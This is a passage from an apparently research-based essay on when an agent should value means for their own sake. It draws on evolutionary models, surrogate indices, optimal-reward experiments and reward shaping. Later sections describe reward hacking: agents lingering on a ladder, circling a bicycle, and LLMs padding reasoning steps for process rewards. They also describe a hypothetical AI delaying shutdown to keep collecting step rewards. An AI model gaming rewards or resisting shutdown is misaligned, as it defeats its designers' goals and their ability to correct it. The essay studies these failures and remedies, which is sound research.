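This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, which can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red seems to be a half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower if you list all the colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, since we rely on one whenever we learn from a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her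 distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Greaves worries about the complex cases, where we have reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects but no agreed way to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population, and that change could matter more than the lives saved. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

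Greaves suggests that a rational person might then have a set of probability functions instead of one. On the most permissive rule she considers, an act is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value according to every function in the set. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that, on a rule like this, a donor who cares about the whole future may have no reason to fund bed nets rather than a charity that grants wishes to sick children.

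More power can raise the stakes without helping the founder tell whether her fund will do more good than harm. Suppose her successors will do 10 points of good if they use the fund well and 10 points of harm if they use it badly, and she can only narrow the chance that they use it well to between 40% and 70%. The fund's expected value is then between −2 and 4. If she doubles the fund, its expected value is between −4 and 8, and she still can't tell whether it is positive. A bigger fund may also attract lawsuits, taxes and rivals, so the yearly chance of losing it could rise as it grows.

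DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that because we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, people who want the best overall consequences for everyone should suspend judgement about which strategy achieves them. DiGiovanni applies this to gaining resources, since even someone who saves quietly might miss an urgent project that would have done enormous good, or inspire others to miss it. DiGiovanni argues that we can't show that the benefit of wiser successors outweighs even these seemingly minor worries.

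*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that the argument has no clear boundary between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems we don't. For example, if a button were certain to cause a catastrophe overall, we would know not to press it, so at least some comparisons of total consequences must be possible.

Another reply is that an altruist in 1800 who promoted peace, careful thought and good institutions would have done well by our standards without foreseeing anything about our world. DiGiovanni answers that two centuries of human history are weak evidence about effects on all sentient beings for all time, because quite different forces might determine those effects.

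Tarsney studied a simpler version of the problem, in which unrelated events have some chance each year of wiping out whatever difference an act has made, much as the founder's fund has some chance each year of disappearing. He finds that acts aimed at the far future can still have the highest expected value, but on some plausible assumptions this depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. His models address whether effects last, but not whether we can tell good effects from bad ones.

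The cluelessness objection is hardest to answer for someone who wants the best outcome for everyone, forever. The founder only wants trees on a hillside. She has to know whether her fund will make the forest more likely to stand, not whether it will make the 23rd century happier. Old plantations and landowning charities are relevant evidence about whether a forest will last. Her narrow goal makes it easier for her to justify relying on such a general means.

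### Predicting the result from early measurements

The founder could also judge her work by early results, such as seedling survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to forecast long-run outcomes from early results by combining two sets of data. One comes from an experiment too recent to have long-run outcomes. The other contains both short-run and long-run outcomes but doesn't show who received the treatment.

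Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. In school records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher rate. In an experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. The predicted increase in the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

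The forecast is right on average if three assumptions hold. The groups in the experiment must be alike apart from the treatment, which random assignment ensures. The relationship between scores and graduation must be the same in the experiment as in the records, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. And once we know a pupil's scores and background, knowing the size of the pupil's class must tell us nothing more about whether the pupil will graduate. This is the *surrogacy* assumption:

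W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y the long-run outcome, S the short-run measures and X the background facts. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail. One is that the treatment affects the outcome by a route that the measures miss. For example, small classes might improve behaviour, which could help pupils later without raising their test scores. Adding more measures can help capture such routes.

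Alternatively, something unmeasured may affect both the short-run measures and the outcome. People with plenty of free time use a website more this week and are more likely to use it next year. A redesign that gets everyone to click more doesn't give anybody more free time, so a forecast based on the usual pattern will be too optimistic. In the worst cases the measure improves while the outcome gets worse, as with certain heart drugs that steadied patients' heartbeats but increased deaths.

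### A test in California

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a randomised trial from the late 1980s of GAIN, a California programme that helped people on welfare find work. They tried to predict the trial's nine-year results in Riverside, where it had 5,445 participants, from the first few quarters. They learned how early outcomes relate to later ones from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

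| | Effect on employment rate | Effect on quarterly earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual average over nine years | 6.4 points | $249 |
| Average over the first six quarters | 11.7 points | $327 |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | 6.1 points | $239 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have badly overestimated the long-run effect. The index accounted for the decline, but only when it had enough data. With a single quarter of data, it predicted an employment effect of only 1.1 points.

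The test was a little easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. Those quarters account for about 30% of the total effect on employment, so the index had to predict only the rest.

Athey and colleagues had the later data, so they could also check their assumptions. Among Riverside participants with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters, those in the programme had almost the same long-run employment as those outside it, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside did about one point worse than people elsewhere with similar records. If that gap is the same for everyone, it doesn't bias the estimated effect, because it cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

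The surrogacy assumption could not have been tested without the later data, and the forecast depends heavily on it. Without that assumption, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect on employment between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran similar tests on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used. They suspect this is partly because the short-run measures missed some of the ways the treatments worked. The forecasts' standard errors were about half those of the actual long-run results, so a researcher might accept a small bias in exchange for the added precision. They couldn't establish whether the error grows as the outcome gets further away, which the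 founder would most like to know.

Businesses have had some success using early measures to predict results over shorter periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an effort by *The Boston Globe* to increase its subscriber revenue over three years. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues report that at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

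The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook stopped using some of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on the radio service Pandora, forecasts from observational data were sometimes wrong even about the direction of the effect.

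### Which stand-ins can anyone check?

All these tests compared a forecast with a long-run result that was eventually observed. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a platform can't validate a surrogate index without at least some long-run experiments. An index that works for one kind of change may fail for another, and platforms have less evidence about harmful changes because they stop bad experiments early.

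A good predictor can also fail once people try to influence it. If users who return to a platform after seven days tend to still be using it after 60, the platform could send everyone a notification on the seventh day. More users would return that day, but this might do little to keep them for 60 days.

The founder can check parts of her plan. She can use records of past foundations to estimate roughly how often funds like hers survive, and she could estimate *q* by seeing how often foresters recognised earlier threats in time. For the trees, she could link several shorter forecasts, using seedlings to predict saplings, saplings to predict young trees, and so on. But errors build up with each link. With four links, each with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the first measurement and the last would be only about 0.41, assuming that each stage depends only on the one before.

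Linked forecasts also assume that each stage will lead to the next as it did in the past. The people who planted oaks for Sweden's navy could not have learned by measuring the trees that ships would later be built of steel.

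## When does it help to make an agent value the means themselves?

Most decisions about the forest will fall to the founder's successors, so she has to think about what they should want. She could choose trustees who care only about the forest and let them work out what helps it, or trustees who also care about some of the means for their own sake, like a treasurer who hates to see the fund shrink. The second choice looks worse at first, because trustees who want only the forest will save or spend depending on which helps it, and a love of money seems to add only mistakes.

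Yet natural selection seems to have made us value the means themselves. It favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, but people want food, sex and status for their own sake, and few try to have as many children as they can. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as evidence that people will give up expected offspring for other things. They ask why evolution didn't make us desire only offspring and treat food as a means.

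### Too few children to learn from

One reason is that children provide slow and noisy feedback. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) considers someone who must learn from experience which of two options is better. Anyone who judges by the number of offspring will often get it wrong, because nobody has enough children to make a good sample.

Suppose a child has a 60% chance of surviving in one valley and a 40% chance in another. A parent who raises three children in each, and then settles where more of them survived, will pick the worse valley about 32% of the time. Suppose also that hunts succeed on 60% of days in the better valley and 40% in the worse one. Someone who simply likes eating, and who hunts for 100 days in each before choosing, will pick the worse valley about 0.2% of the time.

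Valuing good hunting for its own sake helps only if places with good hunting are also good for children, which no individual lives long enough to check. But over many generations, people whose tastes led them to places where children survived left more descendants. Robson says that the utility function in effect replaces one person's experience with that of a great many. He compares it to the scores in a chess program, which a programmer could estimate from a large number of complete games. The taste for food is then something like a surrogate index already fitted to our ancestors' lives.

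A creature with such tastes can also manage with very little reasoning. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) uses a related model to show that the right utility function, combined with a simple rule of thumb, leads to the best choices evolution could produce, even if the individual has no beliefs about probabilities.

### A small bias towards eating

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an animal that reasons about consequences, but imperfectly. It can accept or refuse a meal, and it survives to breed with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it refuses. The animal has an impression of each probability, and it takes both impressions equally seriously even if one is much less reliable. It gets a utility of 1 if it breeds and 0 if it doesn't, and eating adds *y* whether or not it breeds. So it eats if its impression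 of *p*, plus *y*, is greater than its impression of *q*. Mutations produce animals with different values of *y*, and those that breed most often take over the population.

In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. Working out how often different animals would breed gives these results:

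| What the animal values | Chance of breeding |
| --- | --- |
| Breeding only (*y* = 0) | 50.0% |
| Eating only | 50.0% |
| Breeding, plus 1/3 for eating | 52.5% |
| Breeding only, with a correct impression of *q* | 55.6% |

An animal that cares only about the real goal does no better here than one that eats every meal it can get. A mixture with *y* = 1/3 does best, closing about 44% of the gap between the first animal and the last.

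The best value of *y* is 1/3 because of the close calls, where the animal is undecided about eating. With *y* = 0, these occur when *p* equals the animal's random impression of *q*. In those cases *p* averages 1/2, which is more than 1/3, so the animal would do better on average to eat. Raising *y* makes it accept less promising meals. When *y* reaches 1/3, *p* averages 1/3 in the close calls, and raising *y* further would do more harm than good.

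The best value of *y*, the animal's liking for food, depends on the mistakes the animal makes in close calls, not on how much food benefits it. If the animal judged every meal correctly, the best *y* would be zero, however vital food was. If its judgement is almost worthless, the best *y* can be large enough to override that judgement completely. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. We can put it off for a few seconds, but we are unlikely ever to have good evidence that we should stop.

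Selection can change how much an animal likes carrots far more easily than it can correct the animal's beliefs by building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and the ones that eat the right amount will leave more offspring. Individuals can't learn everything in time either, since a famine may follow many generations of plenty.

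### Why a belief might not be enough

If the founder only tells her successors that money is useful or that fire is dangerous, they may later revise those beliefs, sometimes for bad reasons.

Samuelson and Swinkels compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and nothing happens on the other 999 crossings. A poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but survivors learn not to eat another one. People who cross the swamp safely get no such warning, though they have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings. If they just believed that swamps were dangerous, each safe crossing would be a reason to worry less. A fear that persists despite reassurance protects them better, which may be why so many of us stay afraid of a snake after hearing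 that it's harmless.

Fire could be like this for the forest. Trustees who have seen thirty years without a fire may decide that clearing dry brush is a waste of money, but a warden who can't stand the sight of dry brush will keep clearing it.

### Combining two sources of information

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the animal misjudges its evidence. Rayo and Robson show that a built-in taste can help even someone who reasons perfectly but lacks information that evolution has already used.

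They treat the problem as one of delegation, with Nature as the employer and the individual as the employee. Nature has a signal *s* about things that stay the same over evolutionary time, for example that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual has a signal *t* about local conditions, such as where the prey is today. Nature can't tell the individual what *s* is, but it can shape what the individual wants. The individual then chooses an action *x* using *t* alone. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, Nature can get exactly the action that somebody with both signals would choose, by using a utility function of the form

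U = y + α(x, s)

Here *y* is the number of offspring and α is an extra liking or dislike for the action itself. The conditions include that the action has diminishing returns and that a higher value of either signal is a reason to do more of the action.

Suppose a person is choosing how much fat to eat, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount. Nature's signal puts the ideal at 10 units and the person's own signal puts it at 4, but Nature's is three times as precise (its variance is a third as large). The best estimate from both is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4, or 8.5. Someone who cared only about offspring would eat 4 units, because they have only their own signal. Rayo and Robson's formula gives the utility function y − 3(x − 10)², where y is the number of offspring and x is the amount of fat eaten, and a person who maximizes it eats 8.5 units. The second term reduces the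 average squared error to a quarter of what it would be otherwise.

The extra term pulls the person towards a particular amount, so someone who already ate more than 10 units would want less. An argument for valuing a means therefore doesn't justify wanting as much of it as possible.

These models show that built-in tastes would have been useful, but not that we have them for this reason. Rayo and Robson accept that evolution could in theory have produced equally good choices in other ways, and that the way it took may have been an accident. Some evidence fits their account. In experiments they cite, monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes quickly learned to fear them by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. If a general taste for having options also evolved, the same reasoning could explain it.

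### The optimal reward problem

People who build learning programs can test the idea directly, because they can choose what a program wants. Programmers usually make the program's reward the same as their own objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat them as two separate things. The designer, or evolution, has an objective *F* that scores the agent's whole life. The agent has an internal reward function *R*, which it learns to maximise. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

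R\* = arg max E[F(h)]

where *h* is the history that results when the agent lives by *R*, E is the average over possible histories and environments, and "arg max" means the *R* that makes this average largest. The answer depends on the agent as well as on the objective, because two agents with the same reward may behave differently. If the designer's own objective is one of the candidates, the best internal reward can never do worse than it.

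In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The objective counts only the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't count towards it, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04, compared with rewards of 0.5 to 1 for having eaten. Some reward functions made water so attractive that the agent was rarely thirsty but did badly on the objective.

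Reward functions can evolve without anyone running a search for them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it during their lives. Births and deaths depend on age and energy, so rewards that help the population grow should spread.

### Two agents with poor information

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave agents specific handicaps and looked for internal rewards that would make up for them. Most of their experiments took place in small mazes where the designer wanted a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible.

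One maze has three corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees a worm only when standing on it and doesn't remember where it has looked. The best internal reward that Sorg and colleagues found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. They measured the latter as 1 − 1/c, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

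| Agent | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Rewarded for eating only | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for doing something different | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse than one given no reward, because it tended to get stuck looking in the same place. The internal reward kept the bird moving to places it hadn't visited lately, which is roughly what it would have done with a memory.

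In another maze, the quickest route to the worm goes through a dark room of two squares that the bird can't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for eating went in and out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. It ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best internal reward strongly penalised being where the bird's predictions tended to fail (a weight of −0.963), and gave smaller positive weights to eating (0.267) and to trying unfamiliar actions (0.047). A bird with this reward took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 90.3 for the best possible agent that avoided the room.

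Sorg and colleagues then put the bird in a maze where a large fan blew it away from the worm. The bird's model of the world couldn't represent the wind properly. When rewarded only for eating, it ate 33.5 worms per 1,000 steps. With the reward from the dark room, it ate 78.2, nearly as many as the 80.6 it ate with a reward chosen for the windy maze. The dark-room reward still worked because it addressed the bird's own weakness, which had not changed. Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that two small mazes are not much evidence, but a designer may know an agent's weaknesses better than the places it will end up in.

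These experiments support giving a limited agent goals other than the designer's, but they don't show that resources are the right goals. Novelty and predictability are very different from money and influence. The closest thing to a resource in the experiments is water, and only a slight concern for it helped.

### What happens as the agent improves

Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead the bird could plan. In this version it could always see the worm, which was at most eight steps away. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so its reward made no difference. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward for eating only. Between these extremes, the internal reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

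However, Sorg and colleagues searched for a new internal reward at each planning depth. They could always choose the designer's objective itself, so the advantage of an internal reward could at worst shrink to zero. An agent that improves but keeps its old reward could end up doing worse than it would with the designer's objective.

An experiment in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) shows how much this can matter. An agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or learn to use them as bait for fish, worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn because the agent has to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it.

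When the agent had between 12,000 and 25,000 steps to live, the best internal reward made worms very attractive and punished eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it wouldn't have lived long enough afterwards to make up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored fish and punished eating worms. Agents that shared the designer's values needed about 40,000 steps before fishing was their best strategy, so the right internal reward let an agent benefit from fishing in a much shorter life. But an agent given the reward that was best for 25,000 steps would keep avoiding fish however long it lived.

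These comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find a good internal reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, included it by dividing an agent into two parts. One part, the critic, uses the designer's objective to keep adjusting the internal reward, and the other part acts on that reward. In a small maze, this agent did better than an ordinary planner when each had less than about 0.22 milliseconds of computing time per decision. With more time, it was better to use all of it for planning. In the board game Othello, the divided agent needed much more time to plan to the same depth, but it still played better than an ordinary planner given the same time per move.

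### What the founder would need to know

Making an agent value a means for its own sake helps when the agent is bad at working out what serves the real goal, the means keeps serving that goal, and whoever sets the agent's values knows something about the long run that the agent doesn't. Each of these conditions can change after the values are set.

Suppose the person eating fat learns more, and her own signal becomes nine times as precise as before, which makes it three times as precise as Nature's. If it still indicates 4 units, the best estimate from both signals is 5.5. But her utility function keeps the old weight of 3, so she still eats 8.5. Without any built-in taste she would eat 4, which is now closer to the best estimate than 8.5 is.

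A change in the environment can cause the same problem even if the agent learns nothing. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which was useful when food might run out but makes little sense with a supermarket nearby. Rayo and Robson note that contraception has weakened the link between what we want and how many children we have.

The founder's main difficulty is her limited knowledge. Natural selection operated over thousands of generations, and Singh and colleagues could try out 3,240 reward functions, but she has only one hillside. She can learn about fire from foresters, who have seen many woods burn, so she has good reason to hire a warden who can't leave dry brush alone. She knows far less about whether a treasurer who loves the fund for its own sake would make the forest more likely to be standing in 200 years.

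Her successors will also learn things she doesn't know, so they should give her judgement less weight over time. A treasurer who loves the fund for itself has no reason to do this. She could copy Bratman and colleagues' divided agent and have a separate board reset the treasurer's targets every few years. That would work as long as the board still wanted a forest and could tell whether the targets were helping to grow one.

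## What goes wrong when a means is valued as an end?

Some people come to value money for itself, like the treasurer who hates to see the fund shrink. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because people want it only for what it buys. Yet the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and it can keep growing while the desires it was meant to serve fade. Mill thought we come to want power and fame for themselves in a similar way, because they help so much with our other wishes.

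Mill did not think this was always a mistake. His final goal was happiness, and someone who loves money is happier for having it, so the money has become part of their happiness. He approved of such desires until they did more harm than good to the general happiness. This defence works because a love of money can add to happiness directly. It does not cover the treasurer, because any enjoyment he gets from a large balance does nothing for the trees.

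The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives regularly become independent of the needs that first produced them. In his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker, and a businessman who has long been financially secure works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. Allport also cites experiments in which rats trained to follow a long path kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one.

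The rats may only be acting from habit. Mill pointed out that people can keep doing something from habit when they no longer want it for itself. A trustee who hoards from habit, unlike one who loves the fund, might stop when somebody asks what the money is for.

Organisations sometimes encourage this attachment on purpose. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explains that a bureaucracy needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it makes them care about the rules more than is necessary, as a margin of safety. The officials' loyalty then moves from the organisation's purpose to the rules, which Merton calls displacement of goals. His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Officials decided that Balchen's trip to Antarctica had broken the five years of continuous residence he needed to become an American citizen,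 although he went with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

Merton describes how this happens but doesn't measure how often. The same strictness presumably also stopped some officials from doing favours for their friends. An organisation might therefore reasonably accept a few cases like Balchen's if valuing a means slightly too much always did only slight harm.

### A small reward in the wrong place

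Marklund and colleagues prove that it can instead lead to the worst possible result. They judge a policy by its *average reward*, which is the reward it earns per step in the long run, without discounting:

r_π = lim E[(r(S₀) + r(S₁) + … + r(S_T₋₁)) / T] as T → ∞

Here π is the policy and S₀, S₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through. Let r\* be the highest average reward that any policy can earn. The *relative value* of a state, V\*, is the expected total of r(Sₜ) − r\* when the agent starts there and follows the best policy. (Strictly, it is the limit of the discounted total as the discount factor approaches 1.) It measures how much starting in that state raises or lowers the agent's expected total reward, compared with earning r\* at every step.

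Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | Reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and then starts again. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

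Now suppose the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward that is correct except at the instrumental goal:

| Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy average if the agent moves | Proxy average if it stays | True average of the policy with the better proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

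On a scale that goes up to 100, an error of 1.5 points does no harm, while an error of 2 points produces the worst possible agent. The terminal goal still has by far the highest reward, but the agent can reach it only about once every 102 steps, whereas it can collect a point at the instrumental goal on every step.

To cover more than one kind of error, Marklund and colleagues define a *degree of conflation*, β. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and starting point,

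r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

The proxy shifts from the true reward at β = 0 to the value function at β = 1. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 and the terminal goal a reward of 100, but their values are about 97.1 and 99.0 if we set the relative value of the common state to zero. Value is almost as high just before success as at success, so mixing in even a little of it greatly raises the instrumental goal's score. With these numbers, staying becomes the better policy once β exceeds about 2%.

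According to a theorem by Marklund and colleagues, this happens for any minimum degree of conflation above zero, provided M is large enough and ε small enough. Every policy that is best by the proxy then has a true average reward of −1. The proof in their appendix assumes that ε is less than a third of that minimum and M is more than 9 divided by the square of that minimum. For a minimum of 3%, that means an ε below 0.01 and an M above 10,000. These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, since an M of 100 was enough in the example.

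The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an agent can rarely visit high-reward states but can often visit states with high value and below-average reward. If the agent could stay at the terminal goal and earn 100 points on every step, it would not leave to earn 1 point per step at the instrumental goal. The founder's position is closer to the bad case because her reward comes only once, in the 200th year, and she can hold a fundraising dinner every month.

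In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a reward function learned from people's judgements. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned function gave a high score for being on the ladder, apparently because a successful player would be there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine a designer who wants an AI system to shut itself down and rewards it for each step towards doing so. The system might put off the final step to keep collecting rewards for the earlier ones. This reason for avoiding shutdown differs from the one in Bostrom's argument, where survival is useful for some further goal.

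### Why people reward progress

Designers who can't write down a reward function often try to learn one from people's choices. In a common method, a person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. It assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip and, if the totals differ by *d*, pick the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% when *d* is 0 and about 88% when *d* is 2.

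But people also consider where a clip is heading. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends with the car about to crash, and the second shows it escaping with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because only the second includes damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people add the value of a clip's last state to the rewards in the clip. In the three-state example, suppose one clip shows the agent staying in the common state and another shows it reaching the instrumental goal. People will nearly always choose the second, because it ends one step from a large reward. A method that attributes choices to reward alone can account for this one only by assigning the instrumental goal a high reward.

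They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. With ε at 0.01, an agent trained on that reward would stay at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than about 1.01. Longer clips reduce conflation because they contain more of the actual reward, but in the example, conflation above about 2% was too much.

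Other researchers think people judge an agent's decisions rather than the states it reaches. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) defends a model in which people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A method that treats these preferences as judgements of reward instead learns each action's *advantage*, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −1.97, so an agent that stayed there would lose about 1.97 points on every step.

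If the learned advantages are exactly right, the best policy is unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues note that agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly in several test environments. Small errors could easily matter, because an agent can keep raising its total score by repeating an action that should score zero but scores slightly above it.

The two models also predict the same preferences between single steps from the same state when each step's result is certain, so both can fit the same choices. What the agent learns then depends on whether the designer attaches the learned score to being in a state or to the decision to go there.

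*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a way to learn from people's choices without treating all of them as evidence about reward. The designer fits a reward function and a value function to the choices at the same time, so that a preference for the ladder can count as evidence about value. The agent could then maximise the reward function alone. This addresses the right problem, but the example shows how accurately the designer might have to separate reward from value.

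### Bonuses that cancel

Designers often add smaller rewards along the way to a goal, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may wander at random for a very long time before it first succeeds. The best internal rewards in the previous section helped limited agents for a related reason.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent collected reward on the part of each circle that went towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

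In Klassen's simpler version, an agent loses a point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal, that move scores 2 and a move away from it scores −1. An agent that keeps moving back and forth gains a point each round trip, so without discounting it can earn more than 100 points by never finishing.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a particular kind of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent goes from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

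F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. By their theorem, a policy is optimal with these bonuses if and only if it is optimal without them.

Suppose an agent goes round a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and γ is 0.9:

| Move | Bonus | Discount | Discounted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 1 | 2.70 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
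| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.81 | −4.86 |

The total is zero. Written with symbols, it is

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(A) − Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(A) − Φ(A)

The potentials of B and C each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In the same way, the bonuses along any path of *n* steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so it lowers every policy's score equally and can't change which policy is best.

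The agent still gets a bonus for reaching a useful state, but it loses that bonus when it leaves. Without discounting, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal in the earlier example gets a bonus of Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 for each extra step, so it receives only its true reward of −1.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, such bonuses have the same effect as starting the agent with value estimates based on the potentials. The designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess about which states are useful, which experience can correct. A poor guess can slow learning, but it doesn't change the agent's goal.

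The same problem arises when researchers train language models to reason. They often use a second model to score each step of a solution, although the steps matter only as a means to the right answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) finds that a model can then earn a very high total score by repeating unnecessary steps. If every step scores 0.8, ten unnecessary steps add 8 points. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward under two such scoring methods rose quickly while the text became repetitive and the answers less accurate.

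One remedy in the 2024 paper rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next step's. The rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow, so padding adds no reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes another remedy, which uses the lowest of the future scores instead of their sum, so adding steps can't raise the result.

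### Penalties for gaining power

When the bonuses for a means cancel out, they give an agent no reason to keep collecting it forever. But they don't help if the true reward is wrong, or if power really is useful for earning it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will sometimes get the reward wrong and want to correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment.

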